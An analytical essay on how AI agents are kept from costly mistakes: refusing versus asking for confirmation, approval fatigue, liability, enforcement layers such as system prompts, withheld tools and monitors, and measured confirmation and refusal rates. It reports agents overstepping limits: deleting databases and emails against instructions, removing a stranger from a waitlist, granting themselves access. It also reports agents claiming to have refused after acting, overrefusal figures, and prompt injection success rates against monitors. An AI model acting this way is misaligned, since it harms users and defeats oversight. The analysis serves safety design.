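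Errors that look like successes are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. An email to the wrong Anna is a silent fault because it looks normal unless someone reads the address.

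Each request can also make the next one less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in one session. In 31, the request displayed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. An agent that asks about every $3 risk may lose the user's attention before a $300 one comes up. Asking therefore costs more than the ten cents in the example, because it can also lead to worse decisions later.

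However, approval fatigue is a better reason to ask for approval less often than to ban bank transfers. Most people rarely make transfers, so refusing them removes few approval requests, and people may pay more attention to an unusual request than to a routine one. A developer can also add an automated check, which fatigue doesn't affect. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands shown to the human testers.

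It is less clear whether such a reviewer would catch an ordinary mistake with money. Unlike a command that deletes a database, a transfer to the wrong Anna does not look dangerous, because it looks the same as a transfer to the right one. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic later built a separate check and user approvals into Claude Duet, its agent for working in people's accounts while they are away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* reports that Duet is still not allowed to trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with approval.

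### Attacks and rare disasters

Prompt injection raises p because it can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have done correctly. OpenAI tested the finished Operator on 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and 23% of them still worked, though OpenAI considered only one of those cases truly concerning. The 23% isn't an estimate of p, since most web pages contain no attack. If the agent encountered an attack in one task out of a thousand, and the attack worked 23% of the time, p would rise only from 5% to about 5.02%.

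The bigger problem is that an attacker chooses the agent's mistake. Without an attacker, an agent might send the rent to the wrong person, but an attacker will try to take the largest sum available and make the request look routine, which both raises L and lowers d. With a ban, the attacker gains nothing by fooling the user, provided the agent sticks to the ban under attack.

This argument is weaker for some newer agents. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's automated review mode. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's equivalent mode was 5.83%.

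Rare disasters can make refusing better than asking even without an attacker. Suppose that 99 out of 100 mistakes with some kind of transaction cost $5 and the hundredth costs $20,000. The average is about $205, so refusing is better than asking even with attentive users. Tests can easily miss such disasters. If one happens once in 10,000 errands, a trial of 100 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. *Agents' Last Doubt* similarly argues that, in learning from experience, a single trial of each option can rank the options differently from their true expected values.

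Some agents, mostly programming agents, have caused large losses. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. PocketOS lost an estimated three months of data.

Agents can also make large-scale mistakes with email. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it then deleted hundreds of emails from her real inbox. Yue said the larger inbox had forced the agent to compress its record of the session, which caused it to lose her instruction.

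These cases support limits on what agents can do, but they don't clearly favour refusing over asking. Yue had told the agent to ask, and it didn't. The agent could have lost an instruction never to delete anything in the same way. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, a Japanese article on agent accidents, describes an agent on the programming service Replit that wiped a database, destroying more than 1,200 records, after a user had told it 11 times not to change anything. A ban would have prevented these losses only if something more reliable than the agent's memory had enforced it.

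Another response to rare disasters is to limit the possible loss. This can be done for payments, but nothing comparable limits the harm from a misdirected email. Kiplinger, a personal finance magazine, relays advice to give an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If the account holds $50 and can't go overdrawn, a mistaken payment costs about $50 at most, and asking is better than refusing under the original assumptions. Claude Duet uses a related arrangement for purchases. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, the business owner approves each purchase and Duet then pays with a virtual card.

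### Who pays for a mistake

A mistaken payment costs the user less if they can recover the money, which in the US depends partly on how the agent paid. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal analysis from June 2026, says that a transfer from a consumer's bank account is presumed to be authorised if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent did something they never intended. Credit card customers have more protection, since they can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. A bank can generally hold a customer to a wire transfer if it followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

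A $500 mistake may therefore cost the user more as a bank transfer than as a card purchase. Operator asked before purchases and refused banking transactions, which fits this difference. But OpenAI didn't mention liability when it explained the refusals, so the match doesn't show that the law influenced the policy.

The law is less settled when a user blames the company behind the agent. According to Mondaq, existing rules don't resolve such disputes. In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood finds arguments for holding the consumer, the agent or the merchant responsible for a mistaken purchase, but no definitive ruling on which of them is responsible.

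It can also be hard to prove what a user authorised. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* imagines a shopper who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The shopper authorised a purchase, but perhaps not this one. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In November 2026, Kiplinger named American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against an agent's incorrect purchases.

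This uncertainty could make a developer more cautious than its users would be. The user gets the full benefit of a successful transfer, while the developer earns a small part of a subscription fee and might face a claim for the whole loss if the transfer goes wrong. Refusing avoids the dispute, but asking also offers some protection because it creates the missing evidence that the user approved a particular payee and amount. Where the law already puts the loss on the user, the developer has less financial reason to refuse. Liability is therefore a plausible reason to limit spending, but a weak reason to ban transfers instead of asking the user to confirm them and keeping a good record.

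### Lost usefulness

A ban prevents the failures, but it also prevents every successful errand. If a mistake would cost $20, asking is worth about 69 cents per errand in the example above, and refusing is worth nothing. Bans on whole categories block many errands like this. For example, a ban on banking transactions would stop an agent from moving $20 between a user's own accounts, where there is little to lose.

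One reply is that the user loses less than the full value of the errand, because an agent that won't make a transfer could still find the invoice and work out what the user owes, leaving only the payment. This weakens the objection, but it also shows a problem with valuing refusal at zero, which is right only if the user then gives up or does the job without mistakes. When the agent asks, errors get through in 0.86% of errands. If users make the same mistake more often than that by hand, asking is safer than refusing, however large the loss. But if users catch only 13.6% of the agent's errors, errors get through in about 4.4% of errands when the agent asks, and refusing looks better again.

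A developer can't assume that a task becomes safe once the user does it, because people make mistakes online too. *SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five agents on websites with manipulative designs, which push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The people avoided the manipulation 67.5% of the time and the best agent 68.3%. Avoiding a sales trick is different from choosing the right payee, though, and someone paying their own landlord knows things that the agent doesn't.

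A more selective agent would refuse only the dangerous transfers, but it would have to recognise the danger before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks, one that they should carry out and one with a single change that made carrying it out wrong. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A ban on all bank transfers is cruder, but the agent can apply it as soon as it reads the request, before it touches the account.

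### Users who switch to less careful tools

Refusing doesn't protect a user who then gives the same job to a riskier agent. If a mistake would cost $200, asking first loses the user 86 cents on average, and acting without asking loses $9.05. Refusing looks better than asking by that measure, but it would do more harm overall if more than about one in ten refused users switched to an equally error-prone agent that didn't ask.

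Claude Code's users readily remove safeguards. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests off. These users were avoiding questions, though, so a developer who replaced a ban with more questions might drive away just as many people. The figures don't show how many users leave after a refusal.

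*O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report from Playtech.ro, summarises a study of about 7,500 runs by programming agents. Claude Code and two similar products went beyond what the user had asked for in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks for permission before continuing.

How much switching matters depends on how well users check. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, asking is barely safer than acting without asking, and nearly nine in ten refused users would have to switch before refusing did more harm than asking. A developer that believes its customers read confirmations carefully therefore has more reason to worry about driving them away than one that thinks they approve everything.

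### Adults who accept the risk

Even if a ban prevents losses on average, an adult may reasonably object to it. People are free to make risky investments and to hand their savings to a careless relative. A customer who understands that an agent may make mistakes should arguably also be free to let it move money between their own accounts.

In some cases, the answer to this objection is that the action could harm people other than the user. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes an Australian named Andrew who used OpenClaw with Claude to book a class. He asked whether it could move him up the waiting list. It removed someone ahead of him, and couldn't put them back when he asked. Harm to strangers is also a reason for an agent to refuse to decide on job applications, but it doesn't justify a ban on moving the user's own money.

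To justify refusing instead of asking, a developer has to argue that users misjudge the risk they are accepting. The confidence of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants is some evidence of this, and Yue, whose job is to make AI systems do what people want, admitted that she had become overconfident. But people also misjudge the risks of investing, and the usual remedy is to warn them. If a developer published how often its agent sent money to the wrong place, customers could decide whether the time saved was worth the risk.

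Anthropic gives users much of this freedom. In its permissions guide, it describes a "Skip all approvals" setting, in which Claude acts without asking and without automatic checks, and advises users to choose it only if they completely trust everything the task involves. Yet Anthropic prohibits Claude from trading stocks in the user's browser. The company seems to let customers decide whether Claude interrupts them, but to decide for itself whether Claude may carry out a few kinds of transaction. That is easier to defend as a limit on the service Anthropic is willing to provide than as protection for customers, who can still make the same trade by hand.

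## How a restriction is built into the agent

OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction because it existed only in the record of the session. A developer can put a restriction in more durable places: the model's training, the written instructions included in every session, the rules of the surrounding product, the choice of tools, and checks that run outside the model. Most agents combine several of these. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that one is rarely enough because an attacker can exploit a well-trained model if the software around it is badly configured or one of its tools can do too much.

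### Training

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model in Operator with one based on its newer o3. It fine-tuned the new model, meaning it trained the model further on specialised examples. Some of these taught the model OpenAI's "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals", which separate situations that call for different responses, such as adding shoes to a cart and buying them.

A training example of this kind would typically pair a situation, such as a finished email on the screen, with the response the developer wants, such as asking whether to send it. Training adjusts the model until its responses fit the examples, without the developer ever writing the boundary into the model as a rule. The model can also respond sensibly to cases that no example covered. If it has learned to ask before sending email, it will probably also ask before posting on a neighbourhood forum.

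The agent will probably ask before taking a risky action, but it might not. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that safeguards in the model shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do. A model whose training examples all had a button marked "Buy" might not ask before clicking a "Next" button that places an order. More examples of asking should reduce such misses, but they may also make the agent ask about harmless steps. OpenAI lists a missed confirmation among the risks of ChatGPT agent and relies partly on watch mode to limit the damage.

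Training also applies only to the model that was trained. OpenAI had to train the o3 version of Operator on the boundaries again, using the same datasets and techniques as for the GPT-4o version. A developer who finds a mistake in the boundaries has to retrain the model or correct its behaviour another way, and writing an instruction is usually the quickest alternative.

### Written instructions

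A system prompt is text that the developer gives the model at the start of each session, before the user's request. Operator's full system prompt, posted online as *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, gives the date as 24 January 2025, the day after launch. It divides Operator's work roughly as follows.

| Response | What the prompt covers |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | Adding items to a cart and other intermediate steps |
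| Confirm | The last step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account changes and moving files |
| Hand over | CAPTCHAs, passwords and payment details |
| Refuse | Tasks that could cause harm, such as theft or fraud, and anything to do with lyrics, alcohol, cigarettes, controlled substances, weapons or gambling |

OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse bank transfers, share trading and job applications, but the prompt doesn't include these limits, which were Operator's strictest. OpenAI said that it trained the o3 version to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, so the first version's refusals probably came from training too.

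A developer can change a prompt without retraining the model, so prompts are useful for rules that are new or oddly specific. Willison (2025) guessed that lyrics were on the list because the music industry is quick to sue. The prompt also takes priority over the user's message, at least in principle. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on cases where the two conflicted, and the model passed only if it followed the system prompt. A refusal needs this order of priority if it is supposed to hold whatever the user says.

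A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Willison was amused that OpenAI relied on an instruction to keep Operator from solving CAPTCHAs. Instructions can also contradict each other. Under Operator's prompt, the model must ignore any instructions on the screen, but it must also confirm with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. If a calendar entry is titled "Do not move", the model could follow the first rule and ignore the title, or follow the second and mention it to the user. Mentioning it is plainly better, but the model has to work that out itself, so even a written rule depends partly on training.

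### Product rules

The software around the model enforces some rules itself, without relying on the model to follow them. In ChatGPT agent, for example, OpenAI's software turned on watch mode when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task.

Watch mode works only if the software recognises the context as sensitive, which may be harder for a company's private webmail than for Gmail. It also detects whether the user is present, which is easier than detecting whether they are paying attention. OpenAI described watch mode as a rule for the visual browser, but ChatGPT agent could also reach services such as Google Drive through connectors, which are direct links to other software. The rule may not cover actions taken through those connectors.

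Blocking whole sites is a blunter product rule. OpenAI prevents ChatGPT agent from visiting certain sites associated with illegal or harmful activities. Under Operator's prompt, an agent that sees a "Site Unavailable" page should tell the user instead of trying again, which suggests that the block itself prevents access and the instruction only prevents pointless retries. Blocking a bank's site this way would reliably stop transfers there, but it would also stop the agent from checking a balance.

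Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets the user set permissions for each site. According to Anthropic, someone who chooses "Always allow actions on this site" will still get a request before Claude downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Sending a message isn't on that list. A user who permanently allows actions on their webmail site may therefore be relying on another safeguard to stop Claude from sending an email they haven't seen.

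EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reports that Claude Duet doesn't offer takeover yet because its users can't watch or take control of its browser. Instead, the user types the password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the browser in the cloud. This protects the password equally well, but Duet lacks the two Operator safeguards that let a user see a mistake as it happens, so it has to rely more on the checks it makes before acting.

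### Withheld tools

An agent can't send an email if it has no means of sending one. The developer, or an administrator at the user's company, decides which tools and accounts the agent gets, and any attempt to use others fails.

Removing only the ability to send email was difficult with Operator, because it worked through a virtual mouse and keyboard, and its prompt lists no separate tool for sending email. Operator used the same click tool to open a message and to send one, so OpenAI couldn't remove that tool to prevent sending without also preventing Operator from opening messages. OpenAI could have blocked email sites entirely, but then Operator couldn't have read or sorted mail either. This may be one reason OpenAI relied so heavily on confirmation.

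Connectors allow finer choices because they offer reading and sending as separate functions. Until July 2026, Claude's connector to Microsoft 365 office software could search email but not send it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. It can now send email and manage calendar events, but only after an administrator has consented to the wider permissions and turned on the new tools. Claude's access to Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, is still read-only. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also choose which tools each group of employees gets. A cautious firm could therefore let Claude write drafts and leave the sending to people, provided the connector treats drafting and sending as separate tools.

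Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers a similar choice for folders on the user's computer. The agent can have read-only access, full access, or permission to read and write but not delete. The last option prevents accidental deletion, but the agent can still destroy a document's contents by overwriting them.

At launch, OpenAI limited network access from ChatGPT agent's terminal, a tool for running typed commands and programs. The agent could use it to fetch images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics, but not to send data freely. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations so that a prompt injection could not extract personal details from it. OpenAI said it might revisit both limits.

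A developer can also provide a tool but lock it until the user agrees. Anthropic's *Security* explains that Claude Code can only read by default and must ask permission to do more. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, connects to Gmail, Outlook and calendars. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that the agent stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, including accepting an invitation. The user can approve that one action or choose "Always allow", which unlocks the same function for the rest of the session.

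Withholding a tool fails if the agent can get the same result another way. Removing "send" from a connector achieves little if the agent also has a browser signed in to the same mailbox. Anthropic has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways round a restriction. Vivek Vuppala, a developer of business software, describes a simple case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team had built an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, without being told to.

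Vuppala proposes enforcing the limit in the application that receives the command. If the application can identify the caller as an agent without the right to grant access, it can refuse the command regardless of why the agent sent it. This takes work, and Anthropic calls the isolation of Claude Code's tools safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new ability.

### Checks outside the model

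A second model monitored Operator's screen, and OpenAI called it the primary defence against prompt injection. OpenAI left this monitor unchanged when it replaced Operator's main model in May 2025. The company could add new suspicious patterns to the monitor within hours, far faster than it could retrain an agent.

A screenshot on Willison's blog shows the monitor making a mistake. A user was making a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request". The monitor treated the caption as a possible attempt to give Operator instructions and paused the run. The user could then choose "Keep paused" or "Mark safe and resume", so the false alarm took only a click to clear. But it suggests that the screen alone gives a monitor little to go on, since the same words could be a joke or a planted instruction depending on where they appear.

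The monitor also checked for planted instructions, not for the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's list of safeguards against those mistakes includes watch mode, refusals and confirmations, but not the monitor. An email to the wrong Anna contains nothing suspicious, so the monitor would let it through.

Anthropic's Claude Duet has a check better suited to this kind of error. According to Help Net Security, a separate automated system assesses whether each action matches what the user intended. Before certain actions, such as making a payment or deleting information, Duet also has to show the user an approval card with the proposed action, its destination and its content, including any message recipients. Both the check and the card are outside the model that does the work, so text on a web page can't trigger the approval.

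Another classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. Sending health or financial details requires the user's explicit consent, though an instruction to send them can count. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages.

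Actions that don't need a card go through the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, as The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* explains that the classifier, when Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code, judged each action from the conversation but without the results that the agent's tools returned, such as the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withheld these results deliberately, which made it harder for planted text to mislead the classifier but also left it with less information. If the agent had looked up two people called Anna and picked the wrong one, the evidence might have been in the results that the classifier didn't have.

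When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Some such limit seems necessary, because an agent looking for a safer way to finish a task may instead find a way around the block.

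Claude in Chrome uses both approaches. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one classifier that scans incoming content for prompt injections and another that checks each action before it runs.

### "Clear my Friday and tell everyone I am ill"

Suppose Nadia wakes up ill and gives this instruction to an imaginary agent with all five layers. Her Friday calendar contains a dentist's appointment, a meeting she organised for six colleagues, a call organised by a client, and an entry titled "Visa interview, do not move".

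The agent's abilities depend first on its tools. With read-only access to Nadia's calendar and email, it can list the four entries and write a message for her to copy, but it can't delete or send anything. Nadia may call this a refusal, although the agent hasn't declined anything. If its memory is off, it also can't recall from an earlier conversation whom she usually tells when she is ill.

If the agent does have the tools, refusing would be an overrefusal, because cancelling meetings and announcing an illness are ordinary tasks outside the categories that OpenAI told Operator to refuse. Operator's instructions also didn't require it to find out whether the user was really ill. But a well-trained model should notice that the request is vague. "Everyone" could mean the seven people Nadia was due to meet or her whole company, and she probably doesn't want to cancel the visa interview. The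 agent should ask about both before it changes anything.

Next, the agent opens Nadia's email. If it uses a browser, she may have to take over to sign in, and watch mode will pause the work if she closes her laptop and goes back to sleep. An agent with a connector may not need her to sign in or watch, which is more convenient while she is ill but gives her fewer chances to notice a mistake.

The agent then asks for approval to clear the calendar. Deleting the team meeting may send a cancellation notice to all six colleagues, and declining the client's call may notify the client. Some of these people could therefore hear from Nadia before she has seen any message. An approval card reading "Remove 3 events" would be accurate but would omit the notices, which she can't undo. A better card would list the events and who will get a notice.

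Finally, the agent drafts the email. Under Duet's rules, Nadia's instruction can count as consent to say that she is ill, but it shouldn't count as consent to reveal her diagnosis. If the agent has copied the diagnosis from her doctor's email into the draft, the classifier ought to block the message. The intent check compares the draft with her request, but it may not catch a recipient list that is too broad, since an email to 400 employees fits the word "everyone". Nadia can check the names on the card, and if she approves, the agent sends the email.

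Real agents have only some of these layers. Under their published rules, the request should go roughly as follows.

| Agent | Clearing Friday | Telling people |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Asks before deleting events | Asks before sending, and pauses if Nadia stops watching her mailbox |
| Claude with a search-only Microsoft 365 connector | Can find the events but not change them | Can write the message but not send it |
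| Mistral's Work | Asks before each change, unless she has chosen "Always allow" | Asks before sending, with the same exception |
| Claude Duet | Shows an approval card before deleting events | Checks for sensitive details and shows a card with the message and recipients |

### Learned restraint and enforced limits

A model that has learned restraint can leave the visa interview on the calendar because it can infer from the title that Nadia wouldn't want to lose that appointment, even though she said to clear the whole day. A permission setting either allows the agent to delete events or doesn't. Switching deletion off would protect the interview, but it would also prevent the agent from deleting the dentist's appointment, which she wanted to cancel.

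A read-only connection has the advantage when the model makes a mistake. If the model overlooks the title, or loses an instruction as OpenClaw did, the calendar service would still reject the command to delete the event, however confident the model was. Anthropic gives the example of passwords that never enter the environment where the agent works. The agent can't leak them, whether a careless user, an attacker or the model itself would have caused the leak.

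OpenAI meant its ban on bank transfers to hold whatever the user said, but the published evidence suggests that the company implemented it mainly through training, the least certain layer. Watch mode on banking sites added some protection. Operator had no separate transfer tool to remove, so stricter enforcement would have required blocking those sites altogether. OpenAI accepted a less reliable ban so that the agent could still be useful on them.

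Limiting what an agent can access can let it work more freely within those limits. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could change files only inside the user's project and had no network access by default. The agent needed far less supervision there and made 84% fewer permission requests. With fewer requests, users may also read the remaining ones more carefully.

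The right layer depends partly on the user's expertise. Anthropic built Cowork with a stricter boundary than Claude Code because office workers can't be expected to judge a technical command as programmers often can. By that reasoning, asking the user for approval works well for email. Almost anyone can tell whether a message should go to six named colleagues, and they often know things about those colleagues that no developer could have put in a rule.

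Automated checks like Duet's fall between learned restraint and enforced limits. The working model can't skip them, and they can take some account of context, but they rely on learned judgement and so make their own mistakes. Adding a check is still better than relying on the working model alone, provided the checking model doesn't make the same mistakes, as it might if both come from the same family. When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that could do the work.

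### Approvals the agent can't give itself

An approval is useful because someone other than the agent looks at the action. If an agent has addressed an email to the wrong Anna and can also press "approve", it will most likely approve the email for the same reason it wrote it. The chance of catching an error then falls to almost zero. The record may be worse than having no record, because it will show an approval that no person gave.

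Vuppala makes the same point about agents in companies. He thinks being signed in may be enough for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants approval to require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). The password manager 1Password applies a similar idea to Claude. Whenever Claude requests a login, a person has to approve it in 1Password's own desktop app, and the approval doesn't carry over to a new session.

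It also matters who decides whether approval is needed. Operator's model decided when to ask the user for confirmation, so it could send an email without approval if it didn't recognise that the email needed confirming. Software that holds every "send" command until the user answers an approval card prevents this, but it also asks about some messages that didn't need it.

Even after a user approves an action, the agent may carry out a different one. Nadia might approve an email to six colleagues, and the agent might then add a seventh or rewrite the second paragraph. Vuppala's design records exactly what the user saw, accepts the approval only once, and requires a new one if the details change. The service that carries out the action reads the details from that record and ignores any the agent supplies.

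"Always allow" gives up much of this protection because the user grants permission before the later actions exist, and so can't check the recipients or the wording. Little is lost if the function only reads a calendar. But when the agent sends email, the user again relies on the model's training and any remaining automated checks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* recommends that users stay close when Claude handles money or sends messages in their name, even with its automatic check switched on.

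## How well refusals and confirmations hold

Operator's model determined when to request confirmation, so OpenAI tested how often it did. OpenAI repeated the main test for its next two agents, the o3 version of Operator in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July.

### Three agents of 2025

OpenAI mainly measured recall, the share of cases requiring a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. For the first Operator, it used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It tested proactive refusals on a separate set of synthetic requests. It also measured overrefusal, or declining a request that OpenAI's policy allows.

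| Test | Operator, January | o3 Operator, May | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a needed confirmation, as first published | 92% | 94% | 91.0% |
| The same, as restated in July | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Asked before critical actions | – | 100% (financial transactions only) | 99.9% to 100% |
| Refused high-risk tasks, synthetic test | 94% | – | – |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, July test | 92% | 98% | 89% |
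| Did not refuse harmless chat requests | 55% (GPT-4o: 90%) | – | – |
| Refused allowed requests, agent test | 30% | 13% | – |

The differences in confirmation recall are too small to show which agent was best. With 607 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 92% by about two points either way. In July, OpenAI also reported lower scores for the two older agents than it had first published, without explaining why. ChatGPT agent scored three points below its predecessor's original score, but only about one point below the revised one.

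OpenAI called the 91.0% score an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which apparently means that the agent had asked for confirmation but the test didn't record it. If half the failures were of this kind, the true figure would be about 95.5%. The NZ Herald inferred from the published score that the agent might act without asking 9% of the time. The 9% applies only to actions that call for a confirmation, and the real share was probably lower.

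ChatGPT agent was more reliable on critical actions. In the test, it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, every change to who could access a document, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Most of its misses must therefore have involved less serious actions.

Refusals held less well than confirmations. ChatGPT agent declined 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, although OpenAI meant it to decline all of them. The o3 version of Operator had declined 98%. OpenAI published only the refusal rate, so in some of the other 11%, the agent may have asked for confirmation or failed rather than completed the task.

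A ban that depends on training can fail, so it needs a confirmation step behind it. In the earlier example, where the agent is wrong 5% of the time and attentive users catch most of the errors they see, asking for confirmation lets errors through in 0.86% of errands. If a ban fails 11% of the time and nothing else stops the agent, errors get through in 0.55% of errands. That is only a modest improvement on asking, and the user gives up most of the successful transfers to get it. If the agent still asks for confirmation when the ban fails, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

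### Ten actions in a row

An agent with a recall of 92% can still fail to ask for confirmation at some point in a long task. Sorting out a week's correspondence, for example, may involve ten risky actions. If the agent has an independent 92% chance of asking before each one, the probability that it asks before all ten is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%.

| Recall per action | Asks before all 10 actions | Asks before all 50 actions |
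|---|---|---|
| 92% | 43% | 2% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

In practice, missed confirmations probably aren't independent. An agent that doesn't realise one shop's "Next" button places an order will probably make the same mistake at that shop again. In the extreme case, 92% of users would see all ten confirmations and 8% would see none. Users would still miss an average of 0.8 confirmations out of ten, but the misses would fall on far fewer people, who would have no working safeguard.

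A missed confirmation does no harm if the action was right. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and fails to ask 8% of the time, about 0.4% of its actions are both wrong and unconfirmed. Over ten actions, there is a 57% chance that the agent skips at least one confirmation, but only about a 4% chance that it takes a wrong action without asking.

The 4% may be too low, because the same misunderstanding can lead an agent to take the wrong action and to do so without asking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* warns that a model may misread a page, click the wrong button and do something irreversible during an ordinary task. An agent that mistakes "Send to all" for "Save draft" has no reason to ask before clicking. Confirmation works better when the agent correctly identifies the action but gets a detail wrong, such as when it recognizes that it is making a purchase but has chosen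 the wrong shoes.

### Needless questions and refusals

Recall alone doesn't show how well an agent asks for confirmation, because an agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall and be nearly useless. You also need to know how often it asks when it shouldn't, and OpenAI's January results for Operator don't include that figure.

By March 2026, OpenAI was testing for needless questions. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours measured in conversations typical of ChatGPT. The classification is odd, since a needless question usually wastes the user's time without misleading them. Because the test used chat conversations, the results can't show how often an agent interrupts a task such as shopping.

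Better models still have this problem. OpenAI warns in its developer guide that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It may therefore stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

Amanda Williamson, AI director at Deloitte New Zealand, told the NZ Herald in 2025 how irritating it was to ask an agent to research something, only for it to stop after ten minutes and ask whether she wanted the result as a PowerPoint presentation. The agent then waited until someone clicked "yes". A document in the wrong format is easy to convert, so this question doesn't prevent a serious mistake. But it uses up the same attention as a question about a payment, and a test of confirmation recall doesn't count it.

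Needless refusals were a larger problem for the first Operator. On OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, Operator declined 45% of the harmless requests, while GPT-4o declined 10%. This shows that OpenAI had made the model very quick to refuse, but the 45% rate may not apply to ordinary errands, because the test used chat requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones.

The agent test is closer to real use. Between January and May 2025, the share of allowed requests that the agent refused fell from 30% to 13%. OpenAI found that refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100% over the same period. The new model seems to have been better at distinguishing allowed requests from illicit ones, since a model that was simply more compliant would probably have refused fewer of both.

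OpenAI published this overrefusal score alongside its tests of harmful agent tasks, so the score probably measured refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Operator might have refused requests to send routine emails less often. The two overrefusal tests therefore don't show how many users saw a flat refusal at launch. Measuring that would require a test on ordinary emails and calendar changes.

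An agent can also refuse when it has no reason to be cautious. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent multiple-choice questions designed to detect social bias, the agent scored lower than o3 on the questions that contained enough information to answer. OpenAI traced most of the wrong answers to mistaken refusals.

### False alarms and missed attacks

OpenAI did publish both kinds of error for the monitor that watched Operator's screen. It tested the monitor on 77 prompt injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The monitor caught all but one, a borderline case that didn't fool Operator.

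During one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day by updating it with what the testers had found. This is good evidence that the company could respond quickly, but recall against a new attack method might be closer to 79%.

In the same test, 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct. In everyday use, that share would be much lower, because most screens contain no attack. OpenAI found that the monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, roughly 97% of the alarms would be false. If each task took 50 screens and false alarms occurred at random, the monitor would needlessly interrupt about 15% of tasks, which could add to approval fatigue.

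Operator needed the monitor because many attacks succeeded against the model alone. In OpenAI's set of 31 attacks, 62% succeeded against the model with no protection and 47% when OpenAI relied on written instructions. Further work on the model lowered the rate to 23%. The rate for the o3 version of Operator was 20%, or about one fewer successful attack.

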